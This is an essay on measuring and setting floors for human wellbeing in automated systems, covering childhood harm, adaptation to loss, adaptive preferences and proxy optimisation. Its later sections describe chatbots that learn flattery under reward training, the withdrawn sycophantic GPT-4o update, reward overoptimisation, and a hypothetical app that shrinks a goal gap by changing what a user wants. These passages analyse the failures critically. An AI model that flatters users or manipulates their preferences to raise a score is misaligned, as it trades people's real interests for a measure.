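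In the Global Flourishing Study, the effect of growing up poor varied widely between countries. Adults whose families had found it very difficult to get by when they were children scored 0.27 points lower on average than those whose families had just got by. The gap was 0.92 points in Turkey and zero in Sweden, although the Swedish estimate is imprecise. Generous public services may protect poor children in Sweden, but these data can't establish that.

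A wellbeing floor should cover food, housing and security, not income alone. A monk who has given away his possessions has almost no income, but the monastery feeds and houses him, so he doesn't seem worse off in the way a hungry person with the same income does. Income is a reasonable proxy where no monastery or welfare state provides these things.

### Harm on average and harm to each person

An average can't show how the harm is distributed. The average loss of 0.34 points among abused people could mean that each person lost 0.34, or that one in ten lost 3.4 and the rest lost nothing. These two cases would call for different responses.

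Baldwin and colleagues found a gap of 0.31 standard deviations in mental health problems, which also leaves a lot of overlap between people who were maltreated and people who weren't. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, 38 per cent of maltreated people have fewer problems than the typical person who wasn't maltreated. Maltreatment may still have harmed those people, since they might have had even fewer problems without it.

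*Flourishing in Early Adulthood Among Victimized Children* (Blangis, Arseneault and colleagues, 2026) best shows how much outcomes vary among people harmed as children. The study followed twins in England and Wales from age 5 to 18. Of the 2,066 who took part at 18, 558 had suffered severe abuse, neglect, bullying or domestic violence at home by age 12. These young people did worse on average than the others on most measures, including life satisfaction, sleep and education. But 34 to 63 per cent of them "flourished", depending on the measure, and 39 per cent did so on at least one measure in each of four areas of life.

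On every measure except education, the study counted people as flourishing if they scored higher than a statistical model predicted for someone with the same history of victimisation. Roughly half of any group will beat such a prediction, however badly the group is doing, so these numbers don't show that half of victimised children escape harm. The study does show that outcomes vary widely and that children who suffered more than one kind of victimisation were less likely to do well on several measures.

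Repeating an experiment on the same people gives better evidence about individuals, but researchers can do this only with mild, temporary harms. Van Dongen and colleagues kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions. The same people tended to cope badly each time, while others were consistently much less affected, so some people are more vulnerable to sleep loss than others.

Some people recover well from violence or abuse, but nobody can tell in advance who will, so a system shouldn't expose anyone to either. If a chatbot learns that a user was abused as a child, the harm such abuse does on average justifies asking how he is and offering help. But the chatbot shouldn't assume that he is damaged or treat him as if he were.

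### From a prediction to a floor

In the Global Flourishing Study, adults who had attended religious services every week at age 12 scored 0.27 points higher than those who never had. Adults whose families had found it very difficult to get by scored lower by the same amount. Few people would conclude that a system should set a minimum level of religious attendance for children, so the fact that a condition predicts low wellbeing isn't enough to justify a floor.

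One difference is that churchgoing may not cause the benefits associated with it, since religious families may also have stronger communities. The estimates for Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania were slightly negative, though too uncertain to establish a loss. Even solid evidence that churchgoing helps wouldn't be enough to justify a floor, which also requires a judgement that going without does serious harm. Severe hunger meets that requirement by Doyal and Gough's standard, but never going to church doesn't.

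Some conditions may pass all four tests and still be ones that a particular system should leave to people, so the designer also has to check that the system can do something useful. No floor can undo abuse from thirty years ago, so a sensible floor for an adult covers her present distress and safety. If a child tells a school's chatbot that her stepfather beats her, the system can help prevent further harm by bringing in someone trained to protect her. It may also do damage if it warns the stepfather or sends social workers too many false alarms.

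Suppose a sleep app detects that lonely users sleep badly. Loneliness is a serious harm, but the app can't provide friends, and constant reminders might make users feel worse. Its designers could reasonably avoid features that keep people from seeing others, without taking on a duty to ensure that everyone has a minimum level of social connection.

### What level the data pick out

The obvious floor is no violence or abuse at all. The statistics support this only indirectly, because the Global Flourishing Study asked people whether they had been abused, not how often or how badly. *Sex/Gender Differences in the Effects of Childhood Abuse*, which used the same survey to study later depression, notes that a yes-or-no question can't show whether worse abuse does more harm. But even a small amount of abuse has no benefit to weigh against it, so a designer doesn't need to find the point where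 harm begins.

Most other conditions get gradually worse, with no natural cut-off between safe and harmful. Chen and colleagues modelled depressive symptoms as rising steadily with need frustration, so their results can't identify a safe level. Doctors use cut-offs on depression questionnaires, such as 10 out of 27 on one common form, mainly to balance missed cases against false alarms. A designer can use such a cut-off to decide whom to offer help, but a score of 9 doesn't show that someone is fine.

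Using the same minimum score for overall wellbeing in every country would work badly, even if everyone agreed on which conditions harm people. In the Global Flourishing Study, the average wellbeing score was 8.10 in Indonesia and 5.89 in Japan. If scores follow bell curves, a minimum of 6 would flag about 6 per cent of Indonesians and 52 per cent of Japanese people. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in people's lives, but differences in how people answer surveys and in their ideals of happiness probably explain part of it.

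Laukkonen and colleagues cite the study as evidence of both universal patterns, such as the importance of social connection, and trade-offs that depend on context. The results on abuse fit this, since the effect has the same direction almost everywhere even though average scores vary. It is therefore better to set floors on specific conditions, such as violence, hunger and severe pain, than on a general wellbeing score.

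The table applies the four tests to each condition and gives the floor that the evidence best supports.

| Condition | Size | Causation | Replication | Indifference | Where to set a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need frustration | Passes, but probably overstated | Plausible | Passes among students in four countries | Partly: few participants were indifferent | No clear level |
| Childhood abuse and neglect | Passes | Passes | Passes | Likely, but untested | None tolerated |
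| Loneliness | Passes | Passes for distress, uncertain for early death | Likely | Doesn't apply, since it depends on wanting company | Persistent distress |
| Isolation | Linked to early death | Uncertain | Mostly rich countries | Unknown | No clear level |
| Exclusion | Passes in the short term | Passes in the short term | Mostly Western students | Passes in the short term | No clear level |
| Violence | Passes | Passes for injury, likely for mental harm | Passes | Passes for injury | None tolerated |
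| Chronic pain | Passes | Passes | Likely, but trials mostly come from rich countries | Passes if the pain is distressing | Pain that disrupts daily life |
| Depression and anxiety | Passes | Passes | Passes for depression | Passes if there is distress | Clinical cut-offs, as a prompt to offer help |
| Severe sleep loss | Passes in the short term | Passes in the short term | Mixed | Passes for attention | Varies by person |
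| Poverty | Below the bar for typical cash transfers, probably larger overall | Passes | Passes, with larger effects in poorer countries | Depends on whether basic needs are met | Enough food, housing and security |

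## Whether adaptation shows that a condition is harmless

A floor against disability or poverty looks less necessary if people get used to these conditions and end up as satisfied as before. In psychology, "adaptation" means this return of reported wellbeing towards its earlier level. If people adapted fully to everything, a system that tracks life satisfaction could ignore any lasting loss after the first year or two.

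### Set-point theory

According to set-point theory, each person has a stable level of wellbeing that depends largely on their genes, and events move them away from it only for a while. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes an early version from 1971, in which Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the pursuit of happiness to a treadmill. People judge what happens to them partly against what they are used to, so a pay rise pleases them only until it becomes normal. If the theory is right, no public policy can make a population happier for long.

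In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein put the idea into two equations:

ALₜ = a · Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) · ALₜ₋₁

uₜ = c + f(Xₜ − ALₜ)

*X* is how good a person's circumstances are, and *AL*, the adaptation level, is what the person is used to. The rate *a* determines how quickly *AL* catches up with *X*. The person's feeling, *u*, depends on the gap between *X* and *AL*, plus a constant *c* for things that stay good or bad however long they last.

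Suppose a man is used to circumstances of 80 out of 100, an injury lowers them to 50, and *a* is 0.5. In the first year the gap is −30. His adaptation level then drops to 65, so the gap shrinks to −15, and a year later it is −7.5. If *c* is zero, he ends up feeling as he did before the injury, although his circumstances haven't improved. If *c* is negative, part of the loss never fades. In feedback terms, his reference value has changed, and the equations don't determine whether that is good for him.

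The best-known early support came from a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims' average happiness rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Many readers concluded that people adapt to almost anything.

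The study can't support that conclusion. With 22 people in each group, it had less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the winners and the comparison group. Even so, the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, by 0.75 standard deviations. The study also measured happiness only once, so nobody knows how happy the groups were beforehand. Accident victims might have been happier than average before they were hurt, because outgoing people are more likely to do things that cause spinal injuries.

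Evidence from twins is weaker than it first looked. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated that genes account for 80 per cent of the differences in the stable part of wellbeing, and suggested that trying to be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller". But for wellbeing at any one time, the average estimate is only 30 to 40 per cent. The comparison with height also weakens their argument, because height is highly heritable and average heights still rose in many countries as nutrition improved.

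### What happens after a loss

To test adaptation properly, researchers must follow the same people from before an event until long after it. Large national panels allow this because they interview the same households every year. Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of German interviews in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* to compare each person's life satisfaction in each year after an event with their satisfaction at other times. If people adapt, the later differences should be close to zero.

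People mostly did not adapt to unemployment. Men's life satisfaction was 0.76 points lower on the 0 to 10 scale in the first year without work and 0.85 points lower in the fifth. Over the first five years, the loss adds up to about 3.6 WELLBYs, nearly five times what it would be if men recovered fully after one year. Women lost about half a point in the first year. The estimated losses for women beyond four years are smaller, but they are based on very few people.

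These figures describe people who stayed unemployed. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used a German sample of more than 24,000 people and also followed those who found new jobs. On average, people's satisfaction moved back towards its earlier level but didn't fully reach it, even after they found work. Earlier spells of unemployment didn't make a new one easier, although we would expect them to if people had got used to being out of work.

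Lasting disability has a similar pattern. Lucas followed 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in Britain for a shorter time. Their life satisfaction dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. In a Cardiff thesis on British data, Poole (2022) found that severity, measured by the number of areas of life in which people had substantial difficulty, most influenced how their wellbeing changed.

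People recover much better from bereavement. Of the six events that Clark and colleagues studied, the death of a spouse caused the sharpest drop, but people had mostly recovered after two years. Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2019) found that the effect in Australia also faded by about two years. In other analyses of German data, recovery took seven or eight years.

| Event | Size of the effect | Later course |
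|---|---|---|
| Continuing unemployment | About 0.8 points for men and 0.5 for women in the first year | Little recovery over five years |
| Lasting disability | 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations | Little recovery over about seven years |
| Death of a partner | Largest initial drop of six events in Germany | Mostly gone after two years in some studies, slower in others |
| Divorce or separation | Often worst before the divorce itself | Full recovery in Germany, none within four years in Australia |
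| Major financial loss | Largest total effect of the events compared in Australia | No recovery within four years |
| Marriage | A gain, largest around the wedding | Fades within a few years |

The findings on divorce probably differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Clark and colleagues counted from the divorce, when many couples have already been unhappy for years. Kettlewell and colleagues counted from the separation and compared people with how they felt two to three years earlier. A baseline that includes the worst years of a marriage makes recovery look faster than it is.

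A return to the old level of satisfaction can also hide a lasting effect. Married people's satisfaction drifts back to its level before the wedding. But in a study that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, similar unmarried people became less satisfied over the same years, so the married people had kept a benefit by comparison.

Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, pooled longitudinal studies of family and work events such as bereavement, childbirth and unemployment. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their moods. After childbirth, the two moved in different directions. A system that tracks daily mood could therefore record someone as recovered while that person still thinks their life is worse. Disability seems to affect both mood and life judgements. Kohler and Vanhoutte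 (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who developed difficulty with daily activities and found substantial drops in life satisfaction, mood and a broader measure of quality of life.

Newer methods have mostly not changed the results for job loss and bereavement. In *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2024) tested different ways of handling events that occur close together, such as losing a job and then a partner. The choice of method hardly affected the results for job loss and bereavement, but it slightly changed those for relationships and childbirth.

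Averages still describe many individuals badly. *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden* sorted 450 people into four groups by how their life satisfaction changed around a loss. Life satisfaction dropped and never recovered for about 24 per cent, dropped sharply and bounced back for 14 per cent, and recovered gradually for 16 per cent. For the remaining 46 per cent, it declined slowly throughout, apparently unaffected by the loss. A system designed as if everyone followed the average would stop helping some people too early and intervene needlessly with others.

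### The case that life is going well

Adaptation is common but far from universal. When someone reports high satisfaction after a serious loss, one explanation is that their life is going well and outsiders overestimate the harm.

Disability provides the best evidence for this. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people. About 54 per cent of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected it to be poor. Albrecht and Devlieger called this mismatch the "disability paradox". Their finding is compatible with Lucas's results, because a woman whose satisfaction falls from 8 to 7 after a spinal injury has lost something but still has a good life. Lucas studied people who became disabled during the survey, so his results don't apply to people born disabled.

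Healthy people can greatly overestimate how unhappy a condition makes those who have it. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people to record their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good. The healthy participants expected to be much unhappier on dialysis, probably because they pictured the treatment and forgot about the rest of the week. Because participants recorded how they felt at that moment, the result depends less on how they judge their lives as a whole.

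The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further in *The Minority Body* (2016), arguing that physical disability, like being gay, is a "mere difference" that doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She accepts that a disability can involve particular losses, and that disabled people may be worse off on average in a society that treats them badly. She also distinguishes being disabled from becoming disabled. Learning to live in a changed body can be painful and slow even if the life that follows is no worse.

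Barnes objects to explaining away what disabled people say about their own lives. If a gay man in a hostile town says he wouldn't want to be straight, few philosophers would put this down to low expectations. Anyone who responds differently when a blind woman says she wouldn't want to be sighted needs a reason, and it can't be that blindness is bad, because that is the claim in dispute.

The lasting drop in satisfaction after disability is evidence against her view but doesn't refute it, because disabled people often also lose jobs and income and have to use buildings designed for people without disabilities. In a 2005 study of older Americans by Dylan Smith and colleagues, people with above-median wealth lost much less wellbeing after becoming disabled than poorer people did. Some of the harm therefore seems to come from circumstances that money can change.

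Bodily symptoms probably matter too. *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury*, a review, describes a study in which patients returned to their earlier life satisfaction unless their skin remained sensitive to temperature. The patients whose skin stayed sensitive may also have had worse burns. Still, Barnes's view is more convincing for stable conditions such as deafness than for those that involve constant pain.

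### The case that expectations have shrunk

The other explanation is that people have stopped wanting what they can't get. Jon Elster, who introduced the term "adaptive preference", compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He considered such preferences irrational because they form unconsciously. He distinguished them from deliberate changes of aim, as when an injured runner decides to focus on coaching.

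Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. There was little reason to think the widows were healthier. They may have been unwilling to complain to an interviewer rather than used to their condition, but in either case a system that relied on their answers would have underestimated how unwell they were.

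Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. A life satisfaction target might have counted the programme as a failure, since it made the women more discontented before their water supply had improved.

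LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptive preferences as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing. Its examples show that a high score can coexist with severe deprivation, but not how often this happens. Unemployed German men were still dissatisfied after five years, and Australians who suffered a major financial loss didn't adapt to it, so hardship often lowers people's scores.

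People may also simply start using the scale differently. A man who compares himself with other patients on his ward may call his life a 7, when he would have called the same life a 4 before he fell ill. His expectations of life haven't necessarily shrunk, and he may still want to walk just as much as before.

### When outsiders may question a preference

Serene Khader's 2011 book on development policy gives a more careful test than Elster's. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

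1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. It formed in conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
3. The person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader doesn't require an adaptive preference to be irrational or unconscious, and doesn't think that people who have one lack autonomy. She wants public institutions to work out with them what a better life would be, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing.

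Khader also warns against three mistakes that outsiders may make. They may assume that someone prefers what they chose when they are making the best of bad options. They may overlook a trade-off between goods, as with a woman who risks HIV because refusing her husband could mean losing her income and her safety. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Later writers have questioned whether many of the standard cases involve adapted preferences. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who marries a financially stable man because she can't otherwise feed her daughter, and argues that forced choices like hers are not adaptive preferences. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that poor women may prefer better conditions without actively pursuing them, so they can still count as badly off under a theory based on preferences. If so, the remedy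 is usually to give people better options rather than to correct what they want.

Khader's test doesn't settle the argument about disability. Barnes would say that being deaf is consistent with basic flourishing, so a deaf man's wish to stay deaf fails the first condition, and calling it adaptive would treat a difference as a deprivation. Someone who thinks hearing is part of basic flourishing would disagree. The test works best where people already agree on what basic flourishing requires, as they do about hunger and violence.

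### What a system would do with each measure

Suppose a council uses an automated system to decide which tenants need support. Rosa and Viktor both use wheelchairs, and both rate their life satisfaction at 8. Rosa has a job, swims and sees friends most evenings. Viktor hasn't left his fourth-floor flat for two years because the lift is broken, and he says he never much liked going out.

If the system measures only satisfaction, it will treat the two of them alike and leave the lift broken. It may do this even if Viktor was miserable for the first year, because his score has since recovered. A neighbour whose lift broke last week would get priority over him, although Viktor has been stuck far longer.

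If the system uses only conditions, it may classify both tenants as needing help because neither can walk. Rosa then keeps getting offers of treatment she doesn't want, whatever she says about her own life. A better condition to check would be whether a tenant can leave the building. This would avoid some of the problem, because only Viktor is unable to leave.

Health services face a similar problem when they value treatments. Suppose disabled people rate a year with their condition at 0.9, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death, and the general public rates it at 0.6. On the public's figure, a cure adds 0.4 for each year of life, and extending a disabled person's life by a year adds 0.6. On disabled people's own figure, the cure adds only 0.1 and the extra year adds 0.9. If the public's rating is too low, using it undervalues disabled people's lives, but using disabled people's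 own rating may give too little weight to treatment they would still like to have.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

It helps to ask what people who have adapted to a condition would give up to leave it. Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues studied people with colostomies, who have a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Current patients reported about as much happiness as former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, but would have given up about 15 per cent of their remaining lives to be rid of the colostomy and regain the function they had lost.

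Former patients also rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. They had lived both with and without one, which makes their view valuable, but they may have remembered the difficult first months better than the ordinary ones that followed.

Asking whether people would choose the condition again is a stricter test. If Rosa would turn down a free and safe cure, that is good evidence that she isn't just putting up with her disability. It isn't conclusive, because she might refuse only to avoid disrupting a life she has spent years building. If she would accept the cure, she might still be right that her present life is going well, just as someone with a good job may take a better one.

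People's hopes for others can show whether they think their own condition is harmless. Khader points out that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to seek their own good only in some respects. If a mother says she doesn't mind eating last but is determined that her daughter won't have to, she probably hasn't come to believe that going hungry is harmless.

The most direct evidence comes from giving people an alternative and seeing whether their view changes. The council could repair Viktor's lift and ask him again a few months later. If he goes out most days and says he had forgotten what it was like, his earlier answer reflected the limited options he had. If he stays in and is still content, his dislike of going out looks genuine. The trial has to last long enough for him to regain the habit, and he shouldn't have to go out to please whoever is asking. Repairing the lift doesn't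 override any choice of his, so the council can do it before settling which explanation is true.

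## What happens when a system optimises a wellbeing measure

Viktor's score of 8 was misleading even though nobody was trying to raise it. A system that optimises a score will use anything that raises it, including changes that do nothing for the person or make their life worse. Chatbot companies already optimise for whether people like a reply, and the best evidence on this problem concerns that measure.

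### How approval rewards flattery

When developers train a chatbot on the replies that raters prefer, they usually start by fitting a second model that gives each reply a reward, *r*. The standard formula is:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two replies are equally useful but A also agrees with the user, and raters choose A 60 per cent of the time. The formula then gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. Next, the developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If it originally gave the two replies equally often, the ideal result of this training is:

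how often it gives A : how often it gives B = e^(0.41/β) : 1

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the chatbot gives the agreeable reply 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives that reply 98 per cent of the time, so a slight preference among raters becomes almost constant agreement, which no rater asked for.

Real raters seem to have this preference. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the data that developers use for such training and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views.

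OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to its GPT-4o model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

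OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a launch, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

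### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery does harm in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat, half with a chatbot that endorsed what they had done and half with one that didn't.

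People who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were one and a half to three times as large for people who read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

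The participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. A company that optimises for ratings or return visits would therefore keep the flattering version, even though it did more damage.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When members of an online forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51 per cent of cases. These were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse. The effect of flattery on people is less likely to have changed.

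These experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what people had done, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, avoided this problem by adding a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. Their three-week experiment, which linked flattery to lower satisfaction with in-person contact, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters.

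Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group felt more understood by their chatbot and felt better after each conversation. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But their satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general emotional wellbeing was no different.

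The loss of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial. They also chose topics where flattery was likely to do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship. Still, the result illustrates what a badly chosen measure would miss. A system that tracked approval would have recorded a success, and one that tracked mood would have recorded no problem.

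Better advice may not solve the problem, because people can follow sensible advice without becoming any happier. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though some of it concerned serious problems, compared with 60 per cent of the hobby group.

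Discussing a personal problem with a chatbot initially left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby did, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference in wellbeing. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested only a single conversation, and regular use could have different effects.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. On a five-point scale, those who had followed it answered about a point higher than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large among people who had only talked about their hobbies, so it isn't good evidence for the personal advice. But a company that asked its users "Did this help?" could easily conclude that its personal advice was improving their lives.

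### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts to favour "meaningful social interactions", and gave wellbeing as a reason. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that people do better when they interact with others than when they passively consume videos and articles.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe how the company turned "meaningful social interactions" into a number. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. The company then adjusted the points based on how the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, a family photo with 100 likes would have scored 100 points, while an insult that started an argument with ten long comments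 would have scored 300.

Publishers and politicians soon noticed the effects. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. The head of the news site BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the ranking favoured divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Facebook's own researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more prominence. In a company survey that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

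The change had some of its intended effects. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But wellbeing wasn't the only aim. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, also describes the new metric as a response to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

This second aim became important when staff proposed fixing the problem by removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if that meant a significant loss of "meaningful social interactions". By then, the company was protecting the measure from a change meant to serve the measure's original purpose. A spokesman replied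 that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source.

Later research supports part of the criticism. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used ten years of posts from pages and groups to estimate what American users could have seen without the 2018 change. It found that the change raised the political share of posts by 15.5 per cent in the first year and 22.1 per cent over four years. The share rose because other posts became scarcer, while the number of political posts hardly changed. If 18 of every 100 posts were political before, a 15.5 per cent rise means that about 13 of the other 82 disappeared. The estimates depend on a statistical model of Facebook without the change, and they cover posts that people could have seen, not those that appeared on their screens.

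The premise of the change now looks weak too. *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, a meta-analysis of 141 studies with about 145,000 participants, found mostly negligible links between wellbeing and either active or passive use. So even if the ranking had got everyone talking pleasantly, it might have done little for how they felt.

Nobody has shown how the change affected users' wellbeing. In an experiment late in 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. This suggests that the redesigned site wasn't improving its users' lives much overall, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the new ranking. The company could have measured that effect on wellbeing with a similar experiment.

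### Why a proxy parts from its goal

Comments and thumbs-up ratings are proxies, quantities that are easy to measure and stand in for the outcome that matters. A simple way to describe a proxy is:

proxy = goal + error

Suppose a designer has 100 versions of an app and picks the one with the highest proxy score, where each score is the version's real benefit plus an error. The benefit and the error vary independently across the versions, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen version will score about 3.5 but deliver a benefit of only about 1.8, while the version that is truly best would have delivered about 2.5. The designer should expect less benefit than the score suggests, but people are still better off on average than with a version picked at random.

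Random error therefore can't explain why optimising a proxy sometimes makes people worse off. This can happen when the same action raises the proxy's error and lowers the goal. Flattery does this if it improves a reply's rating while making the user less willing to apologise. At first, a chatbot may improve its ratings mainly by becoming more useful. Once usefulness becomes hard to improve, flattery is often the easiest way to raise ratings further.

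Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They optimised language models' answers against a proxy reward, then judged the answers with a larger reward model that stood in for the truth. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score roughly followed this curve:

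true score = d · (a − b · d)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the model's original behaviour, *a* is how quickly the answers improve at first, and *b* is how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). After that, more optimisation makes the answers worse, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Another problem in Facebook's case was that the people who wrote posts could respond to the ranking. Before 2018, a long comment may often have been a sign that two people cared about each other. Once comments were worth 30 points, publishers had a reason to provoke them, and a comment became weaker evidence of closeness. A designer who tests a proxy on old data will miss this, because nobody was trying to raise the proxy when those data were collected.

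### Slow outcomes and fast tuning

Measuring wellbeing directly would avoid some of these errors, but it takes time because wellbeing can change slowly. People can take two years or more to recover from the death of a partner, and a friendship may fade so gradually that nobody notices. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. It withdrew one of them, which made the model flatter users, within days of launch, too soon for even a three-week study of its effects.

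Delay is a bigger obstacle than sample size when testing for effects on wellbeing. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations reliably, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group, which a large company could recruit in an hour. But if the effect takes six months to appear, the company has to wait six months to measure it. In a year it could run two such trials in sequence, or 52 weekly tests of what users like. Unless it deliberately gives the trials more weight, it will base most of its changes on the weekly tests.

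*Position*, by Anderson and colleagues, describes this as a credit-assignment problem. If a user regrets a decision in June, it is hard to tell which of the 200 replies since January contributed. Training works best with frequent, clear feedback, so in practice it relies on whatever feedback is available, such as whether the user kept talking.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that a company train a second model to predict long-term outcomes. Optimising its predictions is better than optimising thumbs-up ratings, but a prediction is still a proxy. If users who mention seeing friends tend to be happier a year later, a chatbot optimised on that prediction could learn to steer people into mentioning their friends, which wouldn't help anyone who didn't then see them. The company would need to keep following up with users and retrain the predictor when its predictions stopped matching how they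 were doing.

### Changing the standard instead of the life

Letting people set their own targets has a weakness. Unlike a thermostat, an automated system can talk to people and change what they want. Imagine that a woman has two close friends and would like five, and an app tries to minimise the gap. It can do this by helping her meet people, which is slow and may fail, or by persuading her that two friends are enough.

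| What happens over a year | Friends | Number she wants | Gap by her current standard | Gap by her original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app helps her meet people | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| The app persuades her that two are enough | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| She makes one friend and decides for herself that three are enough | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the app is judged by her current standard, persuading her to change that standard counts as a complete success, even though her life hasn't changed. Judging the app by her original standard removes that reward, but the app would then keep pushing her towards five friends after she had sincerely changed her mind.

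Most methods for aligning AI systems assume that people's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues instead treated preferences as something a system's actions can change. They showed that the usual methods can then reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compared eight definitions of what the system should aim at, and found that each one either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be very useful.

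They also found that a short horizon can reduce the problem. A system judged only on its next reply gains little from slowly changing what someone wants, while one judged on the next year could gain a lot. This makes the mismatch of pace harder to fix, because a designer who extends the horizon to capture lasting wellbeing also gives the system more time to benefit from changing people's standards.

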